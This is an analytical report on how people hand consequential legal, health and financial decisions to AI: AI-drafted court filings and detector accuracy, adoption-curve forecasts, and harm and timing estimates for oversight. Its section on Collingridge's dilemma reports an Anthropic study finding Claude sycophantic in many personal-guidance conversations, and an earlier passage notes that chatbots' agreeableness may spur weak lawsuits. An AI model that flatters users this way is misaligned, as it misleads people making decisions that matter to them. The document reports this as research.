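Old complaints can't be used to measure how much AI text the detector misses. Shah and Levy cite a benchmark in which Pangram missed at most 3.8%. A miss rate that high would raise the 2026 figure to 18.6%, but Georgetown Law points out that the benchmark included no legal text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, a version of Pangram caught only 32% of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. If it did as badly on complaints, the true share would be 55%. This is an extreme case because legal prose is not much like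 a proof, but missed text could distort the estimate far more than false alarms.

Editing also hides AI text. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing reduced detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. A plaintiff who asks a chatbot which law applies and then writes the complaint unaided may leave no trace. The false-positive rate could also have changed. Georgetown Law cites research showing that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often, and these speakers may have written few of the older complaints in the archive, which lawyers largely supply.

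Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes another way to check detectors, using a test set built from filings in which judges had found invented legal citations, a strong sign of AI use. The researchers estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the examined complaints in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share in San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. The researchers also found that one detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so a trend is meaningful only if the detector and its settings stay the same.

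### What happened to the cases

The two federal studies appear to differ on outcomes. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* contrasts research finding little effect with data showing more dismissals. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes for self-represented cases had barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright wins stayed below 1%. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of freely written complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

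Both results can be true. If about 14% of complaints are AI-written and judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which Shah and Levy would have struggled to detect.

The 7.5-point dismissal gap may also be partly due to the age of the cases. AI-written complaints became more common each year, so they are newer on average than the others. A recent case can be finished only if it ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the comparison. Shah and Levy reduce this problem by comparing only the first 180 days of each case, and the same method would be a good way to test the dismissal gap.

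AI-written complaints contained more legal citations than others (a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words, against 4.4) but did not win more often. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 with AI-written complaints and 28 of the other 333, too few to tell whether AI helped or hurt. Shah and Levy counted 23.3 docket entries per self-represented case in the first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Some of those entries may be further steps that plaintiffs took with AI's help, which a count of lawsuits would miss.

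### Did AI cause the rise?

AI probably caused some of the increase, but neither study shows how much. Complaints that look AI-written are too few to account for all of it. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases in an average quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the added cases are 35% of the later total. When complaints on court forms are included, only 9.8% of complaints are classed as AI-written by the style score. If the two case categories in the sample are typical, visible AI drafting could explain at most 28% of the rise, even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without it. The rest must come from AI help that the score misses or from other causes.

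Georgetown Law proposes economic hardship as the explanation. It points out that household debt was growing, that the upturn in filings began in 2021, and that, by its reading of Shah and Levy's data, self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the last major recession. Shah and Levy, however, describe the self-represented share in that period as stable. People who fall behind on debts usually get sued, so hardship would also be expected to add defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896 while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver for poverty also fell, from 42% to 36%.

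Georgetown Law also suggests that people began suing for themselves in 2025 because federal agencies had stopped bringing cases on their behalf. This could explain part of that year's increase, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the year to September 2024.

Immigration enforcement may also explain the rise in self-represented litigants. Shah and Levy's list of case types includes petitions from immigration detainees, more than half of whom had no lawyer even before ChatGPT. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge expects the court's civil caseload to double in 2026 because of detainee petitions and AI-assisted suits. But detainee petitions can't explain why the self-represented share also rose by seven points in civil rights cases.

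The pattern across case types is more consistent with AI use. Self-representation rose most in cases where a plaintiff mainly needs a well-organised account of what happened, and hardly at all in intellectual property cases, where drafting is a smaller part of the work. The rise was also widespread, with all but six states exceeding their highest count from before ChatGPT.

Raw totals from other courts are much weaker evidence. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in American state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. AI can hardly explain that 11% rise, because Pangram flagged only 1% of federal complaints that year. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) notes a 30% rise in County Court claims between late 2022 and late 2025, but warns that the starting point was unusually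 low and that the courts were recovering from Covid. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 self-represented proceedings in the year to mid-2026, up from 477, but the court's figures don't link the increase to AI.

### Who decided to sue?

Even when AI writes an entire complaint, that doesn't show that AI made the decision to sue. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide by someone who had Microsoft Copilot draft the complaint and then paid a lawyer $150 to review it. AI made these suits much cheaper, but someone who followed the guide got the idea of suing from other applicants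 and had the AI's draft checked before relying on it.

Conversely, a chatbot might convince someone that they have a strong case, and they might then hire a lawyer who writes the complaint without AI. The chatbot's answer would have settled the decision to sue, but no detector would find it in the complaint. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots' tendency to agree with users may lead some people to file weak claims, though neither federal study can test this.

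People who decide not to sue because of a chatbot's advice don't appear in court filings, though that decision can be as consequential as suing. Suppose chatbot advice leads 2,000 people to sue who otherwise wouldn't have, and leads 3,000 others not to sue who otherwise would have. Filings would fall by 1,000, even though AI had changed 5,000 decisions.

Invented citations are the clearest evidence that someone acted on AI output without checking it. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 court cases involving AI errors by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States. The count includes lawyers and covers only mistakes that a court noticed, so it is a poor guide to how often people file AI-written text unchecked. A plaintiff who looks up every citation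 may still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

Courts could learn more by giving a random sample of self-represented plaintiffs a short, confidential questionnaire. It could ask whether they had used AI, whether it had advised them to sue, who else they had consulted, and whether they would have sued without AI. Answers to the last question would be guesses, but they would help distinguish people who used AI to decide whether to sue from those who used it only to write their filings. A survey of people with disputes, like JUSTICE's, would still be needed to cover those who never sued.

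### Similar records for health and money

The closest medical equivalent to a court complaint is a patient's letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Insurers keep these letters with their dates and outcomes, so researchers could run an AI-text detector on them and check whether AI-written appeals succeed more often. They could use letters from before ChatGPT to measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing.

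Insurance claims contain nothing that the patient wrote, but researchers could use them to check what people tell pollsters about skipped visits. The Gallup and West Health poll implies that AI led between 9 million and 14 million American adults to skip a visit in a single month. If adults average four visits a year, they make about 88 million a month, so skipping on that scale would remove roughly one visit in ten, or more. A drop that large should show up in claims, unless AI also prompts a similar number of extra visits. To look for both effects, researchers could compare visits for minor complaints that people often manage at home with visits for conditions such as broken bones, where a chatbot's answer should make little difference. Claims would miss people without insurance, who may have the most reason to rely on AI.

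Court filings leave out people who chose not to sue. Pension and brokerage records avoid this problem because they include savers who could have switched funds and didn't. Researchers could ask the main chatbots the same savers' questions every week and record which funds they recommend. If savers moved towards a different fund within days of a new model starting to favour it, AI advice would be a plausible cause, provided that fees, performance and news coverage hadn't changed at the same time. To find out whether individual savers had followed a chatbot, researchers would need their permission to compare account records with chat histories.

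## How far ahead can adoption curves see?

With today's data, an adoption curve can give a fair idea of how many people will be asking AI about their health in one year, but not in four. An adoption curve shows how the share of a population that has taken up a behaviour changes over time. Polls, usage records and court filings cover only the past, so a forecaster has to extend the curve beyond the last measurement, and curves that fit the same past data can soon diverge. Three curves that fit both of KFF's polls put monthly use at 32% to 37% of adults in May 2027, and at 35% to 63% in May 2030.

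### Two models of how a habit spreads

New habits often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to take them up. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this S-shape:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of people who have the habit at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The midpoint, m, is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and e is about 2.718. When few people have the habit, their number grows at a rate close to r. As the share rises, that rate falls in proportion to the gap between the share and the ceiling. The habit gains the most people per month at the midpoint.

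The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds an account of why people adopt. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes its two routes as intrinsic motivation and imitation through word of mouth. One woman might ask a chatbot about a rash because she already has it open, and another because her sister did. The formula is:

growth in F per year = (a + b × F) × (1 − F)

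F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it equals 1 at the ceiling. The constant a is the rate at which the others adopt on their own, and b is the strength of imitation, which matters more as F grows. Economists usually write a and b as p and q. Suppose a is 0.02 and b is 0.4. At the start, eventual adopters join at 2% a year. Once half have joined, the rest join at 22% a year (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is 11% of all eventual adopters.

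If a is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found that the two models described the growth of household solar panels equally well, because its estimate of a was consistent with zero.

### Projecting health use from two polls

In KFF's polls, 17% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in June 2024, and 29% did in May 2026. These two points are enough to draw a logistic curve once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling. The example below estimates when use will reach 40%, an arbitrary target.

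The first step is to rearrange the formula so that time appears on its own:

ln(p / (K − p)) = r × (t − m)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of current users to people who could still become users. It rises in a straight line over time, so two points fix its slope. With a ceiling of 100%:

1. In June 2024 the left side was ln(17/83), or −1.586.
2. In May 2026 it was ln(29/71), or −0.895.
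3. It rose by 0.690 in the 1.93 years between the polls, so r is 0.358 a year.
4. At 40% it will be ln(40/60), or −0.405, which is 0.490 above its value in May 2026.
5. At 0.358 a year, that takes 1.37 years, so use reaches 40% around the start of October 2027.

The same steps with lower ceilings give very different futures.

| Ceiling | Growth rate r | Midpoint | May 2027 | May 2028 | May 2030 | Reaches 40% |
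|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | November 2028 | 37% | 46% | 63% | October 2027 |
| 50% | 0.51 | October 2025 | 35% | 40% | 46% | June 2028 |
| 35% | 0.85 | July 2024 | 32% | 34% | 35% | Never |

All three curves pass through both of KFF's figures, so those figures can't show which ceiling is right. Another poll in May 2027 wouldn't settle it either, because the curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% would then be only two points apart, less than the poll's three-point margin of error.

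Sampling error in the existing polls matters just as much. A curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach 40% at about the start of 2027 if the true figures were 14% and 32%, but at about the start of 2030 if they were 20% and 26%. Either case would require both polls to be wrong by their full margin, in opposite directions, which is very unlikely. Moving each figure by about two points keeps the rise within its plausible range of 8 to 16 points and gives dates from March 2027 to the end of 2028.

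Two points are also too few to test the shape of the curve. A straight line through them reaches 40% in February 2028, while growth at a constant percentage rate reaches it in July 2027. KFF's figure of 32% in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) can't serve as a third point because it covers the past year.

The launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 provides a rough check on these curves. Hardly anyone can have been asking a chatbot about their health every month before then, though a few respondents may count older tools such as voice assistants. But when traced back to launch day, the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling puts the share of adults doing so at 11%, and even the one with a 35% ceiling puts it at 7%. Use probably grew faster than these curves show in the first 18 months, and more slowly afterwards.

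The Bass model can start from zero because it assumes some people adopt without copying anyone. If it starts at ChatGPT's launch and passes through both of KFF's figures, the ceiling is at most about 42%, and use won't reach 40% before late 2031. But moving the figures by two points each, to 15% and 31%, makes a ceiling of 100% possible again and brings the date back to 2027, so a forecaster could defend any of these dates.

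Rewording a survey question can also make growth appear to accelerate. If the curve with a 100% ceiling is right, 37% of adults will use AI for health every month in May 2027. If new wording added four points to the result, KFF would report 41%, a rise of 12 points in one year after a rise of 12 points in the previous two. Annual growth would seem to have doubled. Pew's change to its chatbot question creates a similar risk, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns of one in Epoch's new monthly survey, which replaced "past week" with "past 7 days", among other changes.

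### Guessing the ceiling

A lack of early data is a general problem with these models. *Predicting future insurance markets* warns that all methods of estimating the Bass model are unreliable when there are few observations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to the early stage of solar adoption missed later quarterly figures by an average of 47%, because the data had not yet begun to form an S-curve. A model of how individual households weigh the decision missed by 16%.

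The ceiling is much easier to estimate when adoption is nearly complete. In the solar study where both models fitted well, the estimated ceiling was 118,600 installations, only 6% above the number that already existed, so there was little growth left to forecast.

One alternative is to ask non-users about their plans. Gottfried and colleagues found that about 70% of Americans who don't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Another 21% said they were at least somewhat likely to start. Since non-users are about half of adults, these answers suggest a limit of about 60% on chatbot use over that year. In the longer run, use would stop at around 64% if everyone who thought they were unlikely to start never did, or at 80% if only those who said "not at all likely" never did, but the survey question covered only the next 12 months.

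Past surveys about the internet give reason for caution about using people's stated intentions to estimate a ceiling on adoption. Pew Research Center's *Who's Not Online* (2000) found that 57% of Americans without internet access said they probably or definitely wouldn't get it. Since half of adults lacked access, this implied a ceiling near 72%. Internet use passed that level in 2007 and has now reached 97%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). The share of adults who said in 2000 that they "definitely" wouldn't go online, about 16%, was itself about five times today's share of non-users. Pew Research Center's later *A new sense of the shifting Internet population* found that 56% of the remaining non-users still expected never to go online, almost the same share as in 2000, although the group had shrunk.

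The longer-range forecast from 2000 was more accurate. It suggested that internet use might match the telephone's reach, then 94% of adults, "perhaps in a generation". Internet use rose from 93% in 2021 to 95% in 2023.

Even a forecast based on a decade of data can be too low. Internet use was 74% in 2007 and 2008 and 76% in 2009 and 2010, so it seemed to be levelling off. A logistic curve drawn through the figures for 2000, 2005 and 2010 levels off at 81%, but use passed that in 2012. Much of the later growth came from older people. Use among those aged 65 and over rose from 43% in 2010 to 89% in 2026, while use among adults under 30 had little room to grow. Only 23% of people 65 and over now use chatbots, so AI use could see a similar later phase of growth among older people.

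*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which concerns companies, argues that a single logistic curve sets the ceiling too low when a technology keeps gaining new capabilities. It instead adds together three curves, one each for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous systems. This is a reasonable description of how use might grow, but each curve has its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, and two polls aren't enough to estimate them all.

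Some technologies stop spreading well before everyone uses them. The share of American adults with home broadband was 77% in early 2021 and 78% in 2026. Monthly use of AI for health may also level off below 100%, since many healthy people don't have a medical question every month.

### Faster than the computer and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, counting from when each reached the mass market. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives comparable figures of 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

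Bick, Blandin and Deming, who made this comparison, have continued their survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) reports that 61.8% were using generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. It also revises the August 2024 figure to 44.6%, five points higher than first published. The rise since August 2024 is therefore 17 points using the revised figure, but 22 using the original.

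This series has grown by just under 10 points in every 12-month period, but unevenly within each year. The two largest quarterly rises, 3.9 points each, both came in the second quarter. Projecting the latest quarter forward would give growth of nearly 16 points a year.

Personal use is more relevant to decisions about health and money, and its growth is slowing. The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), rose by 12.6 points in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but by only 8.9 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. It is still unclear where adoption will level off. A logistic curve through the figures for the third quarter of 2024, the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 has a ceiling of 55%, but moving all three points one quarter later raises the ceiling to 62%.

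The comparison with older technologies also favors AI, because people had to buy a computer to use one, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free. The same applies to Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, which found that around the start of 2026, 64% of adults had used AI in the past month. Verasight calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones, but using a chatbot once a month is a much smaller commitment than buying a television was in 1955.

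A fast start also doesn't imply a high ceiling. Among the three curves fitted to KFF's polls, the one with the highest growth rate has the lowest ceiling.

### What forecasters expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed expert forecasts. It is a Forecasting Research Institute project that regularly surveys 339 specialists. None of the published forecasts concerns delegated decisions about health, money or law. The closest is about companionship and emotional support. The median forecast is that 15% of American adults will use AI daily for these purposes by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040.

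A logistic curve through these numbers, 6% in 2025, 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040, levels off at about a third of adults. It also gives 9% for 2027, close to the panel's forecast of 10% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The experts answered separately for each date and may not have had a curve like this in mind.

The panel also expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts had seen a starting figure of 2%, which a later version of the underlying study raised to about 4%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth would have answered about 37% from the newer figure. Stanford HAI's report gives the experts' forecast as 80%, probably a mistake for 18%.

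Experts disagreed widely. When Murphy and colleagues asked how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected more than half, and the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10%. Experts were also unsure of their own answers, and across all the questions this uncertainty accounted for about as much of the variation as their disagreement did. The median expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share of work hours in 2030 would be below 9%, half the central forecast. The forecasts also date from 2025, when AI models were weaker.

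Commercial forecasts can go out of date quickly. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* predicts that just over half of American internet users will use generative AI by 2027 and almost 60% by 2030. Gottfried and colleagues already put use at 49% of adults, which is about half of adults who are online. Unless EMARKETER defines use more narrowly or includes many children, its forecast requires growth to slow almost immediately to two or three percentage points a year.

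### Users are only one part of the total

All these curves count people, but the number of delegated decisions depends on what those people do:

delegated decisions per year = users × consequential decisions each user brings to AI × share of those decisions that the AI's answer settles

Because these quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If users increase by 5% in a year, decisions per user by 20%, and the share settled by AI by 25% (say from 10% to 12.5%), the total rises by 58% (1.05 × 1.20 × 1.25 = 1.58). The rates add exactly as natural logarithms of the three multipliers, but only roughly as ordinary percentages, which here sum to 50%. A poll that counted only users would show 5% growth while delegated decisions were growing fast enough to double in 18 months.

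The same arithmetic can separate growth in AI use overall from growth in the share of users who ask about health. KFF's monthly health users grew at a continuous rate of about 28% a year (the logarithm of 29/17, divided by 1.93 years). Bick and colleagues' figures for use outside work imply 24%. The difference, about 4% a year, is a rough estimate of how fast the share of personal users who ask about health every month was growing. Most of the growth in health use may therefore have come from new users of AI in general. But the two surveys cover different age groups, and with KFF's sampling error alone, the difference could be anywhere from about −7% to 14%.

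Delegation can keep growing after the number of users stops rising. In the example above, it would still grow by 50% a year if no new users joined. It couldn't grow at that rate indefinitely, because people face a limited number of consequential decisions. If AI settled 10% of them and that share grew by 25% a year, it would reach 100% in just over ten years.

Workplace evidence suggests that use deepens with experience. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks have a majority of workers using it. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. They may have liked it from the start, though the researchers think learning plays an important part.

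The frequency of AI use can also change faster than the number of users. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Wave Two* found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 22% in four months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, so use could become much more frequent. It also notes that two surveys show continued growth in use at work, while one shows a decline.

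The share of decisions that AI settles is the least certain part. The donated chat histories suggest that regular users increasingly ask for verdicts, but Anthropic's records show that people handed over fewer whole tasks after August 2025, so it isn't clear whether this share is rising or falling.

### Jumps and reversals

Both models assume that people adopt a technology one at a time, by choice. But a company can add AI to a product that millions of people already use. More adults read AI summaries in search results (60%) than use chatbots (49%), although many of those who read the summaries never decided to try AI. In an early 2026 KFF poll, 39% of adults said they actively used AI several times a week, while about eight in ten reported some exposure to it.

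If these summaries count, adoption may already have passed the 40% mark. In the same poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year. If 60% of them read the AI summaries, about 41% of adults already get health information from AI at least once a year. This yearly figure isn't comparable with KFF's monthly measure, but it shows how many people a search company can reach without persuading them to open a chatbot.

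Phones and health portals could produce similar jumps. If a hospital group added an assistant to the page where patients read their test results, patients who had never used a chatbot would start receiving the assistant's explanations the next time they logged in. A curve fitted before the change would miss the jump, and one fitted afterwards could overestimate later growth. Suppose such a change added 10 points to the 37% that the highest KFF curve predicts for May 2027. A forecaster who refitted the curve using the 2026 and 2027 polls would expect 66% a year later. If the jump happened only once and growth otherwise followed the original curve, the true figure would be about 56%.

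Use can also fall, which neither model allows. Some people who went online in the 1990s later stopped. These dropouts made up 13% of Americans who were offline in April 2000 and 17% in a later survey by Pew Research Center (2003). Both figures equal about 7% of all adults because the offline population shrank between the surveys. In 2000, the most common reason for stopping was no longer having a computer (21%), and only 8% cited worries about privacy.

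A scandal could have a larger effect on AI use, particularly if a popular chatbot gave many people the same harmful advice. Forecasters can allow for this by adding a rate at which users leave. In a Bass model where people adopt only by imitation, at rate b, use levels off when joining and leaving balance, at a share of 1 − (leaving rate / b). With b at 0.4 and 4% of users leaving each year, use settles at 90% of potential adopters. If a scandal permanently raised the leaving rate to 20%, use would settle at 50%.

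## When does oversight become urgent, and can usage data tell us?

Oversight of AI advice becomes urgent when the harm it could prevent outweighs its cost and there is barely enough time left to put it in place. Usage data helps estimate how many people are exposed, but that is already one of the better-known factors. Most of the uncertainty comes from how often the advice causes harm and how much people then lose, and usage data is a poor guide to both.

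### From users to harm

A rough estimate of harm multiplies six quantities:

expected harm per year = people × decisions each × share acted on × share of those unchecked × error rate × average loss

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the harm to American adults who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and counts only cases where the chatbot advises them to wait and the delay harms them.

| Factor | Central value | Plausible range | Share of the uncertainty |
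|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 40 million | 30–50 million | Under 1% |
| Decisions each per year | 2 | 1–4 | 6% |
| Share acted on | 75% | 60–85% | Under 1% |
| Share of those unchecked | 35% | 20–56% | 3% |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.2–5% | 30% |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $200–$20,000 | 61% |

The number of people comes from Pew's June 2026 poll, and the share acted on comes from the British trial. The range for acting without checking combines the Credit Karma and Uswitch polls. The other three rows are assumptions. Language models working alone chose the wrong level of care in 24% to 42% of cases, but many of those errors would send people to a doctor unnecessarily, and many symptoms pass without treatment. The rate of harmful errors should therefore be much lower, though nobody has measured it for real users.

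With the central values, people make 80 million such decisions a year, act on the AI's answer in 60 million and don't check it in 21 million. About 210,000 of those go wrong, at a total cost of $420 million. If the factors vary independently, the total cost plausibly ranges from about $20 million to $8 billion.

Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Each factor's share is the square of ln(high / low), divided by the sum of those squares. Knowing the exact number of users would barely change the estimate's range, while knowing the exact average loss would narrow it to between $70 million and $2.7 billion. These shares depend on the ranges chosen, but no reasonable range for the number of users is nearly as wide as the one for the average loss.

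Multiplying averages can also hide a concentration of harm. Suppose half of users act unchecked 50% of the time and lose $3,000 per error, while the other half do so 20% of the time and lose $1,000. The averages are still 35% and $2,000, but the true harm is 21% higher than the formula gives. This pattern is plausible, since people who can't afford a doctor have fewer ways to check an answer and may be sicker by the time they get help.

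The $420 million is gross harm, and some of those people would have made the same mistake without AI. The net figure is:

net harm = unchecked decisions × (error rate with AI − error rate without AI) × average loss

If 1.5% of the 21 million decisions would have gone wrong without AI, the chatbots prevented 105,000 errors and saved $210 million. If only 0.5% would have gone wrong, the chatbots added 105,000 errors and cost $210 million. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so it's unclear whether the chatbots reduced or increased errors overall.

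Whether using AI leads to more errors depends on what people would otherwise have done. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a randomised study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous. According to the complaint, AI misdiagnosed ordinary people about as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. That means no additional errors for someone who could otherwise only guess, but someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor is worse off.

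### Starting early enough

A safeguard needs time to take effect, so work on it must start before the harm becomes unacceptable:

latest start date = date when harm crosses the chosen level − lead time

A safeguard's lead time is the time from when work on it starts to when it takes effect. How much harm to tolerate is a political choice that data can't settle.

The EU's AI Act is one case where the lead time can be measured. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026.

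The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of the missing standards. The Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for listed uses such as credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so their lead time is now 6.6 years. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, a lead time of 7.3 years. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU delayed the rules without fixing the law, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems.

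Smaller projects run late too. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Alaska's court system expected to build a chatbot for people without lawyers in three months. It took more than a year because a wrong answer could damage someone's case, so the team had to test and refine the chatbot extensively.

The next table applies the rule to a hypothetical regulator that has chosen monthly use of AI for health by 40% of adults as a stand-in for unacceptable harm. The three dates on which use might reach that level come from the adoption curves. The lead time of 3.4 years runs from the AI Act's publication to its first high-risk rules, and might apply where the main law already exists.

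| Use reaches 40% | Latest start if the lead time is 1 year | If 3.4 years | If 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | October 2026 | May 2024 | Early 2021 |
| June 2028 | June 2027 | January 2025 | Late 2021 |
| Late 2031 | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2025 |

A new law begun in December 2026 would come too late in all three rows if it took as long as the AI Act. A one-year project begun then could still be in time in two of them.

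But the 40% of adults figure measures use, and the level of harm is much less certain. If harm grew by 58% a year, as delegated decisions did in an earlier example, a tenfold error in the estimated average loss would move the crossing date by five years, more than the gap between the first and last rows. Better adoption curves would therefore do little to improve the estimated date unless researchers also measured errors and losses.

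Noticing the problem also takes time. A regulator who waits for two annual polls to confirm a rise could lose a year or more before starting work.

When the crossing date is this uncertain, it makes sense to start now if doing so costs less than the harm from being too late multiplied by the chance of being too late. If drafting a standard costs $5 million and being late would cost $100 million, any chance above 5% is enough. Enforcing a safeguard too early can be much worse than drafting it too early, particularly if it stops people from getting good advice. Regulators could therefore prepare rules now and decide in advance what evidence would bring them into force.

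### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

The AI Act illustrates the first half of this dilemma. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* still include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, all cases where an institution uses AI to make a decision about someone. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital doesn't fit that description, and Colorado's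 law has the same gap.

The second half applies less strongly to chatbots than to cars or power stations, because a company can change a chatbot for all its users at once. An Anthropic study found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people excessively, in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on these patterns and trained its next models on them. In tests using conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, and it used an AI model to grade the replies.

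A quick fix like this is possible only if the company can detect the problem and wants to solve it. It also doesn't restore what people gave up when they began to rely on chatbots. If a health service closed its nurse advice line because most callers had switched to AI, a better model wouldn't bring back the nurses. Collingridge advised favoring choices that remain easy to reverse, which here would mean keeping the phone line open.

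### Large numbers and small risks

One argument for acting now is that even a tiny risk harms many people when millions are exposed. OpenAI reported that about 200 million people a week asked ChatGPT about healthcare in January 2026. If one in 100,000 of them came to serious harm each week, that would be 2,000 people a week and more than 100,000 a year. On this view, regulators who wait for a precise error rate allow harm they could have prevented.

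The same calculation works for benefits, which weakens this argument. If AI persuaded one in 100,000 people to go to hospital in time, it would help 2,000 people a week. A larger number of users increases both the potential harm and the potential benefit, but we can't tell from it which is larger.

The large number of users is a strong reason to study what happens to people after they ask ChatGPT about their health. A $10 million study would cost five cents per weekly user. Such wide use also justifies cheap safeguards that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary, such as making sure chatbots recognise the signs of a stroke.

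### Better advice for people who have none

Others argue that delegation is already a net gain, or soon will be, because models are improving and many people have no professional to ask. Butler notes that AI can explain legal terms in plain language and help people without lawyers organise their story, though it may leave out a step they don't know to look for.

The most detailed evidence for a net gain comes from Choukhmane and colleagues, who simulated what would happen if people followed AI's financial advice for life. They had survey respondents write requests for advice on spending and investing in their own words. They then created 1,000 simulated people, who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each life, the simulation ran through the same steps:

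1. It picked a request written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2 answered the request.
3. A second model converted the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation applied random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, which determined where the person stood the following year.

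When they followed the advice, almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many respondents of all ages had saved little. Nearly all the simulated people invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and the share of their wealth in stocks fell after age 45, as standard financial theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

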